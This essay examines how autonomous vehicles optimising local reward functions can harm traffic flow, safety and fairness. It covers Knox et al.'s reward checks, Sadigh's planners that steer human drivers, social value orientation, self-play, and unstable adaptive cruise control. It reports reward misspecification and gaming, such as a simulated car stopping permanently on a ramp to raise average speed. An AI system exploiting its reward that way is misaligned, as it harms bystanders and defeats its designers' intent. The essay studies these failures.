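# Safety and fairness when AI systems optimise a local reward function: the example of autonomous vehicles

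## What an autonomous vehicle optimises and what its reward leaves out

An autonomous vehicle is driven entirely by software, with no human ready to take over. One that carries paying passengers is a robotaxi. Many times a second, the software scores the vehicle's possible movements and carries out the one with the best score. The reward function is the rule that produces the score. In most published designs, it counts what happens to the vehicle itself: how far it gets, how smoothly it rides, and whether it hits anything. A reward function is local when it counts only effects on the vehicle, or only effects that happen nearby and soon.

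An autonomous vehicle with a local reward can deal well with the car next to it and still lengthen a traffic jam, hold up a bus or block a fire engine, because its reward doesn't include those effects. Economists and traffic engineers studied how individual choices can together produce bad results long before autonomous vehicles existed. With these vehicles, engineers for the first time write down, or train, the objective that each driver maximises.

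### How a planner chooses

The planner is the part of the driving software that compares possible movements and picks one. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes the planner at Aurora, a company that develops self-driving trucks. It proposes a broad set of behaviours that the truck could physically perform, ranks them and starts on the one with the highest score. It then takes in new sensor data and begins again, many times per second. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, describes a similar planner at Motional, a robotaxi developer. A network encodes how road users are likely to move and interact, a generator produces candidate trajectories, and a ranking model scores them over the planning horizon, which is how far ahead, in time or distance, the planner takes consequences into account.

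In symbols, following Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, the planner observes a scene $o$, has a set of candidates $Y(o)$ and picks

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y\in Y(o)} v(o,y)$$

where $v$ is the score. Some newer systems skip this step on the road. A single network turns camera images straight into a trajectory, and the reward does its work earlier, in training, by making high-scoring trajectories more likely.

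The score itself is usually a weighted sum. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, give the common form:

$$R = w_{1}\,r_{\text{safety}}+w_{2}\,r_{\text{progress}}+w_{3}\,r_{\text{comfort}}+w_{4}\,r_{\text{rules}}$$

An invented example shows how such a sum works. An autonomous vehicle is following a lorry at 20 metres per second, and a car in the next lane is coming up from behind at 26 metres per second. The planner scores three candidate plans over the next five seconds. Each plan gets one point per metre of progress and loses six points for each metre per second squared of the vehicle's own peak acceleration, 1,000 points times the probability of a collision, and 50 points for each broken traffic rule. None of the three plans breaks a rule.

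| Movement | Progress (m) | Peak acceleration (m/s²) | Collision probability | Score | Metres lost by the driver behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the lorry | 100 | 0 | 0.001 | 99 | 0 |
| Pull out gently | 112 | 1 | 0.003 | 103 | 15 |
| Pull out hard | 124 | 3 | 0.004 | 102 | 5 |

The planner chooses to pull out gently. The driver behind has to brake and loses 15 metres, a little over half a second. The last column shows this loss, but the sum leaves it out and counts the other car only as a collision risk. If the sum also took off a point for each metre the other driver lost, the scores would be 99 for waiting, 88 for pulling out gently and 97 for pulling out hard, so the vehicle would wait. At half a point per metre, they would be 99, 95.5 and 99.5, and the vehicle would pull out hard, making its own passengers less comfortable to save the other driver time. A single delay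 of half a second is trivial, but delays like it matter when thousands of vehicles make the same choice all day, or when the person behind is in an ambulance.

Engineers in planning and control tend to speak of cost where people in machine learning speak of reward. Cost is reward with the sign changed, so minimising one maximises the other. In *End-to-End Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Suo and colleagues, 2019), for example, a network assigns a cost to each position the car could take within the planning horizon. The planner then samples physically possible trajectories and chooses the one with the lowest cost.

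That cost was learned, whereas the one in the table is hand-written. One way to learn a reward is to search for the function that makes the recorded driving of human experts the most probable choice. Bagnell reports roughly this approach for Aurora, with hand-written guardrails added for situations such as wrong-way traffic, where expert data are scarce. A reward can also be implicit, as in a network that imitates human trajectories and has no written objective beyond closeness to the human. Under the model of decision-making that Aurora uses, giving a trajectory a high probability amounts to giving it a high reward. Such a network presumably picks up some of human drivers' courtesy and some of their impatience, but nobody can tell how much of either from a list of weights.

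### Three ways a reward can be local

In the simplest sense, a reward is local when it counts only effects on the vehicle itself. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a typical example. Its reward adds points for speed and distance along the lane, subtracts points for straying from the lane centre, and ends with a lump-sum bonus for finishing the route or a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. Every term describes the vehicle's own trip. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) tabulates the reward terms in about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The most common are collision penalties, speed and distance from the lane centre. The many rarer terms include the time gap to the car ahead and near misses with pedestrians. None of the terms the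 review defines measures delay to other road users, although it excluded work that trains several vehicles together, where such a term would be most likely to appear.

A reward can also be local in time. Several teams now use the score from NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, directly as a training reward. In NAVSIM's first version, as Yang and colleagues explain, the software plans once and the simulator plays the plan forward for a few seconds in a scene that does not react. Other drivers do not brake in response to the vehicle, so the score cannot include the delay it would have caused them. Training methods often shorten the time horizon further by discounting, which multiplies each later reward by a factor below one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, record one system with a factor of 0.9 per tenth of a second. At that rate, an effect five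 seconds away counts for about half a percent of an immediate one, and a jam that forms behind the vehicle two minutes later counts for practically nothing.

The vehicle also observes only part of the traffic around it. In a traffic simulation from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), each controlled car receives its own position and speed and those of the cars immediately ahead and behind, but no information about the queue beyond them. Real vehicles sense much more than that, but their onboard sensors can't measure delays three streets away.

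A designer can remove one of these limits while the others stay. The reward in that simulation was broad, since it covered the average speed of all the vehicles on the road, but the observations were narrow. Another planner could have observations of the whole street and a reward that covers only its own passengers. The remedy depends on the limit, and could be a reward that covers more road users, a longer time horizon, or information from other vehicles and from the road.

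### Other people's costs

Three ideas from economics and game theory describe what happens when many road users each optimise a local objective. In what follows, $a_i$ is the choice of vehicle $i$, $a_{-i}$ is the choices of everyone else, and $c_j$ is the resulting cost to person $j$.

An externality is a cost or benefit that a choice brings to people whose interests the chooser does not count. If $S_i$ is the set of people whose costs vehicle $i$ does count, then the externality of choosing $a_i$ instead of an alternative $b_i$ is

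$$E_i=\sum_{j\notin S_i}\big[c_j(a_i,a_{-i})-c_j(b_i,a_{-i})\big]$$

In the lane-change example, pulling out gently instead of waiting has an externality of 15 lost metres, all of them borne by one driver.

An equilibrium is a state in which no single driver or vehicle can do better by changing its own choice alone:

$$c_i(a_i,a_{-i})\le c_i(b_i,a_{-i})\quad\text{for every } i \text{ and every alternative } b_i$$

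This condition does not guarantee that an equilibrium is good. Everyone may be making their best available choice, yet all be worse off than under another arrangement that no one can bring about alone.

The system optimum is the combination of choices that gives the best total for everyone under a stated measure, such as total travel time:

$$a^{\text{opt}}=\arg\min_{a}\sum_j c_j(a)$$

A standard measure of the gap between the two is the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost at the optimum.

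Whether an outcome is a system optimum depends on the stated measure. If the measure is total travel time, the optimum can send all the through traffic down one residential street, as long as that saves more minutes than it adds. The total doesn't show who bears the delay, so safety and fairness need separate definitions. Safety here refers to total harm, meaning deaths, injuries and damage to everyone on or near the road. This includes harm from a crash between two other cars that a robotaxi's sudden stop sets off. Fairness refers to how delay, risk and access to transport are distributed among people. A fleet can do well on either one and badly on the other.

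### Rewards that fail at their own job

Researchers had to ask whether rewards described good driving at all before asking whether they covered enough people. The best-known attempt, by Knox and colleagues, is now dated. They surveyed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, in which software learns by trial and error to collect reward. They studied ten of these closely, all from around 2017 to 2020, mostly by writing to the authors for missing details. They applied eight sanity checks to the ten, using simple tests that anyone can run on a reward function without training anything.

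The first check is for reward shaping, which gives points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving instead of for good outcomes. Shaping speeds up learning, but it can make the wrong behaviour optimal. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting erratically. Thirteen of the 19 publications used shaping, including eight of the ten studied closely. None of those eight kept the shaping terms separate from the true objective or argued that the terms were harmless.

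The next check compares two trips that any sensible person would rank the same way. In one, the car drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the calculation, and seven of the nine scored the crash higher. The reward from the original CARLA paper shows how this comes about:

$$r=\Delta d+0.05\,\Delta v-0.00002\,\Delta c-2\,\Delta s-2\,\Delta o$$

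Here $d$ is metres travelled towards the goal, $v$ is speed in kilometres per hour, $c$ is collision damage, and $s$ and $o$ are the shares of the car on the sidewalk and in the other lane. Knox and colleagues take damage to run from 0 to 1 and assume a one-kilometre route at 60 kilometres per hour. A crash at the halfway point then earns 500 for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving the lane and 0.00002 for destroying the car. That last penalty equals the reward for travelling a fiftieth of a millimetre. The crash earns about 501 in total, compared with 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for arriving safely.

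Two rewards passed that check but failed the third test, which measures how often a car may crash before the reward ranks driving below not driving. One of the two, written for crossing intersections, gives about −10.1 for a crash, −1 for sitting still until time runs out and 0.8 for getting across. Driving and sitting still score the same at about five successful crossings per crash, or one collision every 110 metres. The other reward breaks even at about one collision per kilometre. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving over not driving for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States, by a rough estimate of their crash rate. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where the comparison is unfair.) The lane-change sum in the table above also breaks even at one collision per kilometre, because a collision cancels the reward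 for 1,000 metres of progress. On any trip longer than two kilometres, crashing at the halfway point therefore scores higher than staying parked.

A reasonable defence of lenient penalties is that if crashes are punished heavily while the software still drives badly, it learns that its best option is not to drive. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that a comparison system whose only reward term was a collision penalty often did best by standing still. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with software that already drives tolerably, or raise the penalty during training until it reaches its proper value. That seems right, but designers would need to know the proper value, and the eight teams who described their process had all tuned their rewards by hand until the behaviour looked acceptable.

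These numbers describe academic research in simulators, and the scores depend on assumptions about route length and speed. They do not directly measure the software in a robotaxi. But they are hard to dismiss as evidence of how carefully researchers had been writing objectives, and later reviews have mostly agreed. Abouelazm and colleagues found that many designs add their terms together or weight them by hand, that several leave out comfort, that few include fuel and other economic costs, and that none of the rewards adapts to the driving context. They add that the same limits apply to the objective functions in conventional planners, which do not learn by trial and error. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) treats that review as confirmation of the earlier study and notes that even rewards written by language models combine everything into one number. In July 2026, Yang and colleagues reported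 that researchers still usually tune weights by hand, and that a combined score can rise because the software exploits an easy component while overall driving gets no better.

NAVSIM-style scores are an improvement because they treat safety as a gate, so a crash cancels the points for progress rather than being weighed against them. A reward built this way would not rank a car that crashes halfway above one that stays parked.

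A gated score would still rank the gentle pull-out above waiting, because it can describe a safe, smooth, prompt trip well and contain nothing about the driver behind. This fault differs from the one in the CARLA reward, and we can tell them apart by asking whether the behaviour would still be bad if only the vehicle's own passengers mattered. Crashing for 501 points would be, so the CARLA reward is badly written. Pulling out gently would not, so the gated score works for the passengers but leaves out the effect on other road users.

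Pan and colleagues similarly distinguish three errors in designing a reward. A designer can weight the right things wrongly, measure the wrong thing in place of the right one, or measure the right thing over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways can push congestion onto local streets. Their simulation of a highway on-ramp shows that measuring more broadly is not enough to prevent failure. The intended goal was short journeys for everyone, but the reward was high average speed across all vehicles. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the controlled car on the ramp permanently so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

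One of the checks by Knox and colleagues is for missing attributes. All ten rewards failed it when judged against a list that includes effects on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists and the climate. Knox and colleagues call this judgement highly subjective. That is unavoidable, because although arithmetic can show whether a reward scores a crashed car above a parked one, whether it should count half a second of a stranger's time is partly a question about what is owed to people outside the vehicle. A designer who leaves that time out may still have done the assigned job correctly.

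### What outsiders can see

All the rewards with known formulas in this account come from research papers. Companies that run vehicles on public roads describe their planners in outline but do not publish the objective. Hu lists safety, comfort, human-likeness and adherence to traffic rules among the things Motional's system scores, but gives no weights. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the robotaxi company trains its driving software in simulation with "rewards or penalties", but does not state what earns either. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported this limited disclosure as the company revealing "a little more of its secret sauce".

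Companies keep details of their systems secret, which limits what outsiders can attribute to a reward function. Waymo says a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory the learned model produces, so the vehicle may not follow the one that scored highest. When a robotaxi stops in the middle of a junction, the cause could be a narrow reward, but it could also be a checking layer that rejected every trajectory, a sensor fault or a company rule about waiting for remote staff. Someone watching from the pavement cannot run the test that researchers can run in a simulation, which is to change only the reward and see whether the vehicle still stops.

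## Merging and changing lanes: efficient dealings between two vehicles

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) used a simulator to study how changing only a car's reward affects the people around it during lane changes and at intersections. Their planner is a good example of what local planning can achieve between two vehicles. Earlier planners mostly predicted where other cars would go and kept out of their way, which is safe but makes for timid driving. A car that waits on a ramp until a gap opens by itself may wait a long time. Drivers often slow down when they see a car edging in, and the 2016 planner makes use of that.

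### Planning around a driver's response

Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the method in full. It starts from a joint state $x$, which holds the position, heading and speed of both cars. At each time step the autonomous car applies a control $u_R$ (steering and acceleration), the human applies a control $u_H$, and together they produce the next state:

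$$x^{t+1}=f(x^{t},u_R^{t},u_H^{t})$$

The model also gives the human a reward, which is a weighted sum of five features: distance from the road's edges, distance from the lane centre, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to other cars. Sadigh learned the weights from one person's driving in a simulator, in roughly the way Aurora's trucks learn from expert drivers. Let $R_H$ be the human's reward added up over the planning horizon, and $R_R$ the car's.

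A complete treatment would be a game in which each driver tries to influence the other. Sadigh rejects it on the grounds that computers cannot solve such games fast enough and that people don't solve them while driving. The planner assumes instead that the human can tell what the car is about to do over the next few moments, and makes the best of it:

$$u_H^{*}(x^{0},u_R)=\arg\max_{u_H}R_H(x^{0},u_R,u_H)$$

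The car then picks the plan whose predicted response gives the car itself the highest reward:

$$u_R^{*}=\arg\max_{u_R}R_R\big(x^{0},u_R,u_H^{*}(x^{0},u_R)\big)$$

It carries out the first step of that plan, observes the new state and plans again.

To find a better plan, the software needs to work out how the car's reward changes as its plan changes:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^{*}}{\partial u_R}$$

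The product on the right is what the car gains by changing the human's behaviour. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles leaves this product out, so it cannot find a manoeuvre that works only because somebody brakes. Sadigh calculates the human's sensitivity to the car's plan from the fact that, at the human's best response, $\partial R_H/\partial u_H=0$. Differentiating that condition gives

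$$\frac{\partial u_H^{*}}{\partial u_R}=-\left[\frac{\partial^{2}R_H}{\partial u_H^{2}}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^{2}R_H}{\partial u_H\,\partial u_R}$$

The planner uses $R_H$ only for prediction. It has to estimate how much braking would reduce the driver's reward, because that determines whether the driver will brake. The hand-written sum in the earlier lane-change example had no term for the other driver's loss. This planner does compute that loss, but nothing requires the car's own objective to subtract it.

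### What ten drivers did

Sadigh tested the planner on ten people, who drove with a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. In the control runs, the autonomous car's reward was for going fast and avoiding collisions. In the other runs, Sadigh added one term to reward an effect on the human driver.

On the highway, the term added to the car's reward penalised the square of the human's speed. The car merged in front of the person, who then braked. Drivers' squared speed was significantly lower than in the control runs (p < 0.0001), where their speed kept climbing. When the reward favoured moving the driver to one side, the car straddled two lanes, and people shifted to the left or right as intended. At an intersection, the car backed up slightly, and significantly more drivers went first. Nobody had programmed these signals by hand. On average, the drivers moved in the direction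 the model predicted, though they did not match it exactly.

This is good evidence that a car can plan around a person's reactions, although the test was small, with only ten people in a simple simulator. It is weaker evidence about what an ordinary reward would lead to, because in these runs the car was rewarded for slowing people down. However, the 2016 paper also reports that the car merges in front of people just to reach its own goal faster. The later journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), found that a car was more efficient when it planned for the person's response than when it treated the person as a moving obstacle.

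The method depends on the driver noticing the car. In a further study with eight people, described in the thesis, the car edged into a lane or braked slightly to learn whether the driver was attentive or was playing a game on a phone. It identified the driver's state more accurately than a car that only observed. But the underlying reward, which traded safety against reaching a goal, was inadequate. In some cases the car came dangerously close to the driver's vehicle, and there were collisions.

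*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) raised a different worry, that planners based on game theory were making cars more aggressive, and proposed adding a courtesy term to the car's objective. This term also helped explain how people drove in NGSIM, a set of vehicle trajectories recorded on American roads, which suggests that human drivers give some weight to each other's convenience.

### Social value orientation

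Psychologists have a measure for that weight. Social value orientation is a number for how much weight an agent gives to another's outcome relative to its own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, write it as an angle $\varphi$:

$$\text{utility}=\cos(\varphi)\times\text{own reward}+\sin(\varphi)\times\text{other's reward}$$

An agent at an angle of 0 degrees is egoistic and counts only its own reward. At 45 degrees it counts both agents' rewards equally, which psychologists call prosocial, and at 90 degrees it is altruistic and counts only the other's. An agent with a negative angle is competitive and gains from the other's loss. In laboratory studies of people in general, about half are prosocial and about 40% are individualistic.

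In a hypothetical merge, a robotaxi at the end of a ramp can either pull in ahead of a human driver, who would have to brake and lose three seconds, or wait two seconds for the gap behind that driver. Each second of delay counts as −1, and the two plans are equally safe.

| Plan | Robotaxi's delay (s) | Human's delay (s) | Utility at 0° | Utility at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2.1 |
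| Wait for the gap behind | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1.4 |

The robotaxi merges ahead when $\varphi$ is 0 degrees and waits when it is 45 degrees. The choice changes at about 34 degrees, where $\tan\varphi=2/3$. In general, $\tan\varphi$ is the weight on the other person's reward relative to one's own, so subtracting a point for each metre the other driver lost, as in the earlier lane-change example, corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees.

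Schwarting and colleagues use the angle mainly to predict what people will do. Their software tracks a driver, predicts the path that driver would take at various angles, and keeps the angle that fits best. They tested it on 92 merges from the NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101, a congested Los Angeles freeway. In the baseline model, each driver treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes. Compared with this baseline, modelling the merge as a game between egoistic drivers cut the squared error in predicted position by 5%. Giving each driver the best single angle for the whole merge cut it by 18%, and re-estimating the angle from moment to moment cut it by 25%.

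So most of the improvement comes from the angle, and some of it from letting the angle change. In one of the recorded merges, a driver scores as egoistic while blocking the merging car, as prosocial three seconds later while dropping back, and as egoistic again once the other car is in. The angle therefore looks more like a description of what the driver is doing at the time than a trait of the driver. The study's finding that merging drivers are more competitive than the drivers they merge in front of may not reflect a trait either, since a person whose lane is about to end has a reason to push that has little to do with character. *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) adds a more basic objection, that some rewards do not divide into "own" and "other's". Avoiding a collision benefits both drivers, so it is unclear which side of the formula it belongs on.

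None of this settles what angle an autonomous vehicle should have. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a prosocial angle may be desirable, but that a car might also become more competitive while merging, as people do.

### The queue behind the driver who yields

Their model of the freeway has two active cars and treats about 50 others as obstacles. This simplification is sensible for predicting a merge, but it leaves out most of the people the merge affects.

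Suppose the next gap in the invented merge is four seconds away instead of two. Merging ahead delays the human driver by three seconds and waiting delays the robotaxi by four, so the robotaxi merges even at 45 degrees. But if five cars are close behind the human driver and each loses two seconds when that driver brakes, the merge delays other people by 13 seconds in total and saves the robotaxi four. The total delay can be larger still if each driver brakes harder than the one ahead.

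Being considerate to one driver can go wrong in the same way. An autonomous vehicle in the main lane loses two seconds by letting in a car that would otherwise wait five. The pair gains three seconds overall, so at 45 degrees the vehicle yields. But if six close followers also lose two seconds each, the road as a whole is nine seconds worse off. A queue on the ramp could reverse the result again. The angle sets how much weight the vehicle gives the other driver, so adjusting it cannot correct for people the calculation leaves out.

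The same planning technique can serve a wider goal. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018), autonomous cars use their influence over human drivers to arrange vehicles so that the road can carry more traffic. To keep the calculation manageable, each car still models its effect on only one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed.

The 2016 planner takes the human's reward as given, which is reasonable for a single car in a single merge. But if thousands of cars plan on the assumption that people will brake, people will have many chances to learn from it. They might brake earlier, which would increase the planner's reward for cutting in, or they might close gaps to keep robotaxis out, and the prediction would then fail just when the car relies on it. Sadigh accepts that the response model would not work well in adversarial situations. A short study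 with ten drivers can't show how a city's drivers would respond.

The best argument for making autonomous vehicles more assertive is that timid driving harms other people too. Schwarting and colleagues argue that over-cautious cars create bottlenecks, especially at intersections, and are vulnerable to aggressive drivers. They cite a 2018 analysis of crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California, in which human drivers had rear-ended the vehicle in 57% of cases, often because it did something they had not expected. Sadigh later summarised this research in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describing the resulting manoeuvres as more assertive, more efficient and, in many settings, safer. A company that tuned its robotaxis this way could reasonably point to shorter trips and perhaps to fewer rear-end crashes, but neither figure would include the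 seconds lost by a queue in the next lane.

### When self-interest is enough

Vehicles don't necessarily need a reward that covers the whole road. In *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2025) trained autonomous vehicles to choose lanes that would increase their own speed, and found that traffic as a whole improved. They call this collective rationality, where agents pursuing their own interests reach an arrangement that leaves every group at least as well off.

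Chen and colleagues simulated a one-kilometre ring road with three lanes. Autonomous vehicles made up 25, 50 or 75% of the traffic, and each one sensed vehicles within 100 metres. Its reward was its own speed minus a penalty for each lane change. With training, the autonomous vehicles changed lanes less often and gathered in platoons, mostly in the left and middle lanes. The simulated human drivers changed lanes more often and drifted to the right. The maximum flow was 90 to 130 vehicles per hour per lane higher than with the simulator's standard lane-changing rule. A busy freeway lane carries around 2,000 vehicles per hour, so this is a gain of perhaps 5%. The researchers also fitted a bargaining model to the results and estimated that human drivers received about 65% of the benefit.

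This works because autonomous vehicles in this simulation follow one another one second apart, while human drivers stay 1.5 seconds behind any vehicle. Autonomous vehicles that bunch together take up less road, which frees space for everyone, so private and collective interests align. However, Chen and colleagues assumed these following distances because they lacked data on real autonomous vehicles. All the autonomous vehicles also share one network, as if a single company owned them, and the simulation leaves out fully congested traffic because the team's earlier theory predicts no such benefit there.

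Two details weaken the claim a little further. The reward is not purely selfish, because it penalises lane changes partly for disturbing the surrounding traffic. Also, the autonomous vehicles were "at least as well off" only within a tolerance of 4%. In some scenarios they went slower than they would have under the standard rule, by at most 1.5 miles per hour. For the human drivers, the tolerance was only 1%.

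To my mind the more important limit is the road itself.

A ring has no ramps, so no driver on it has to give up time to let another car join. In a merge, when one driver gains, another often loses, and bunching together doesn't change that.

A second kind of evidence comes from self-play, in which a network learns to drive in simulated traffic made up of copies of itself, with no recordings of human driving. The best-known example, Gigaflow, reportedly drove more than three million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car crashed or left the road. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. Each car earns points for reaching waypoints, keeping to its lane and moving along. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh acceleration, but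 not for delaying anyone else.

The cars learned to give way even though their reward contained no penalty for ignoring stop signs. In tests in the CARLA simulator, they stopped at the signs only when another vehicle was approaching. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% there was nobody to give way to, and in 24% the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The reward did penalise a car for its own collisions, and this was usually enough to make it yield.

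It was not enough when each car had to make room for the other. Sometimes a car pulled out to pass a stopped or slower vehicle and met another coming the other way. Both braked, and then neither moved to clear the road. Stand-offs like this and cars that halted in tight turns blocked the route in 17% of scenarios. Gigaflow was hardly ever blocked in the same tests, so self-play need not lead to stand-offs. Its network was about ten times larger, and it had trained on CARLA's own maps.

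Self-play also gives each car unusually compatible partners. Each car learns from its own reward, but they all share a network and so follow the same conventions. Both research groups varied the rewards from car to car to make the traffic more diverse. Even so, *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Gigaflow trained entirely on synthetic maps with vehicles that all handled alike, and *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists moved by the same equations as its cars. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can produce conventions that work well among the copies but are "alien" to people. *SPACeR* (2025) makes the same criticism. Cornelisse and colleagues keep a simple reward for reaching the goal safely and add a small amount of human driving data to pull the network towards human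 habits. Their cars coordinated with recorded human drivers not seen in training.

It is unclear whether policies drive better because they practise against copies of themselves, which is called self-play. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled one car with a policy that also controlled up to ten surrounding cars, and found no consistent advantage for self-play.

### Rewards that count the other cars

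Other researchers put the wider interest into the reward directly. *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (2024) states the usual motive, which is that vehicles designed to maximise only their own payoff may harm the flow of traffic. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) trains vehicle $i$ on

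$$R_i=\cos(\varphi_i)\,r_i^{\text{ego}}+\sin(\varphi_i)\,r_i^{\text{social}}$$

This looks like the formula in Schwarting and colleagues, but the social term covers all the other vehicles together instead of one partner, so it accounts for at least part of the queue. If the social term is a plain sum, it includes the five followers' ten seconds in the invented merge, and at 45 degrees the robotaxi waits. A related design, from research on route choice, charges each vehicle its marginal cost, the delay it causes to all the others.

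Research in this area usually tests a highway merge that succeeds only if another vehicle makes room. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that designers should not rely on human drivers to do this, because their willingness to help varies so much. Its autonomous vehicles are designed to merge safely and maximise the distance travelled by all vehicles. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022), they are meant to form alliances and influence human drivers for the benefit of the group. Sadigh demonstrated the same power over human drivers with a different objective, and a driver who has to brake may not notice which objective the vehicle is following.

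The study that uses the formula above reports that the best angle for traffic lies strictly between 0 and 90 degrees, so more altruism is not always better. This makes sense because a vehicle at 90 degrees gives no weight to its own passengers, who are road users too.

Chen and colleagues observe that when researchers design autonomous vehicles to improve traffic as a whole, the vehicles themselves often do worse. A robotaxi company that adopted such a reward would give its paying passengers slower rides to speed up other people's journeys. Unless its competitors did the same, it would have a commercial reason to keep the angle small.

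## Following the car ahead: how a comfortable gap can make a traffic jam

Drivers further back also matter in the simplest driving task, following another car along a single lane. Nobody has to give way, but one driver's touch of the brakes can still bring traffic half a kilometre behind to a standstill, even if every vehicle keeps a safe distance throughout.

Most of the evidence comes from adaptive cruise control, which manages a car's speed while a person steers. Such a car is not autonomous, but an autonomous vehicle faces the same problem whenever it follows another car.

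### How a small dip grows

The driver of a car with adaptive cruise control chooses a speed and a gap. The system holds the chosen speed on an open road, as Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, and switches to holding the gap when it catches up with a slower car. A standard equation for this second mode, which Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) use in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, sets the acceleration of car $i$ from the gap and the speed difference:

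$$\dot v_i=k_1\,[\,s_i-\eta-t_h v_i\,]+k_2\,[\,v_{i-1}-v_i\,]$$

Here $v_i$ is the car's speed, $v_{i-1}$ is the speed of the car ahead, $s_i$ is the gap between them, $\eta$ is the gap when both cars are stopped, and $t_h$ is the time gap the system tries to keep. The first bracket is the error in the gap and the second is the difference in speed. $k_1$ and $k_2$ set how strongly the car responds to each. The full model also includes a sensor delay.

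String stability is the property that a change of speed shrinks, and does not grow, as it passes back along a line of cars. Any change of speed is a mixture of slow and fast oscillations, so the exact definition covers all of them. Let $\Gamma(i\omega)$ be the follower's speed oscillation divided by the leader's at frequency $\omega$. The line is string stable if

$$|\Gamma(i\omega)|\le 1\quad\text{for every frequency }\omega$$

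Suppose each car enlarges a dip in speed by 5%, and the first driver slows by 2 km/h. The twentieth car behind slows by $2\times1.05^{20}\approx5.3$ km/h and the sixtieth by about 37 km/h. Yet each car can keep a safe gap throughout. If a follower copies the twentieth car's dip one second late, a gap that might be 30 metres shrinks by only about 1.5 metres. A local reward with terms for collision risk and comfort would barely change, because the harm falls on people much further back.

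For the equation above, ignoring the delay, the amplification works out as

$$\Gamma(i\omega)=\frac{k_1+k_2\,i\omega}{k_1-\omega^2+(k_1t_h+k_2)\,i\omega}$$

and its size stays at or below 1 at every frequency exactly when

$$k_1t_h^2+2k_2t_h\ge2$$

A designer can therefore make the line stable with a longer time gap or a stronger response. But a longer gap takes up more road and tempts other drivers to cut in, and a stronger response makes passengers feel more of the leader's small speed changes. A car tuned to follow closely and respond gently can suit its passengers but still fail this condition.

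### Seven cars from 2018

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles of driving. A lead car changed speed in set patterns, such as a drop from 55 to 49 mph, while the test car followed on cruise control. The researchers could not see the manufacturers' software, so they fitted the equation to each car's recorded behaviour at its shortest and longest gap settings. All 14 fitted equations were string unstable.

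They fell well short of the condition above. With the fitted values, its left side is between 0.3 and 0.9, but it needs to be at least 2, and the sensor delay makes the real requirement stricter. One full-size sedan kept a time gap of about 0.8 seconds at its shortest setting. By the same formula, it would have needed a gap of about 2.5 seconds to meet the condition, or a response to speed differences three and a half times as strong.

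The team then put seven of these sedans in a line behind a computer-controlled lead car, which slowed from 50 to 44 mph. Each follower braked harder than the one ahead. The last one fell below 25 mph, the minimum speed for its cruise control, so its driver had to take over. The initial 6 mph drop in speed had grown to 25 mph, an increase of about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted a final drop of 21 mph, so its prediction was, if anything, too low.

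A string-unstable line of cars enlarges only some disturbances. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier test of a 2015 electric car, found instability at both gap settings, but also that moderately long lines of these cars would damp some disturbances. The formula suggests why. For the sedan at its shortest setting, oscillations grow only if they are slower than about one cycle every 23 seconds, and quicker ones die out.

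These tests did not compare the systems with human drivers, and Gunter and colleagues caution that cruise control might still do better than people. The cars are also old now, and manufacturers have had years to change their software, although a 2025 review, *Adaptive Cruise Control in Autonomous Vehicles*, still cites the seven-car tests for commercial systems. The results are better evidence of what happens when designers focus on the car's own occupants than of how a 2026 model behaves.

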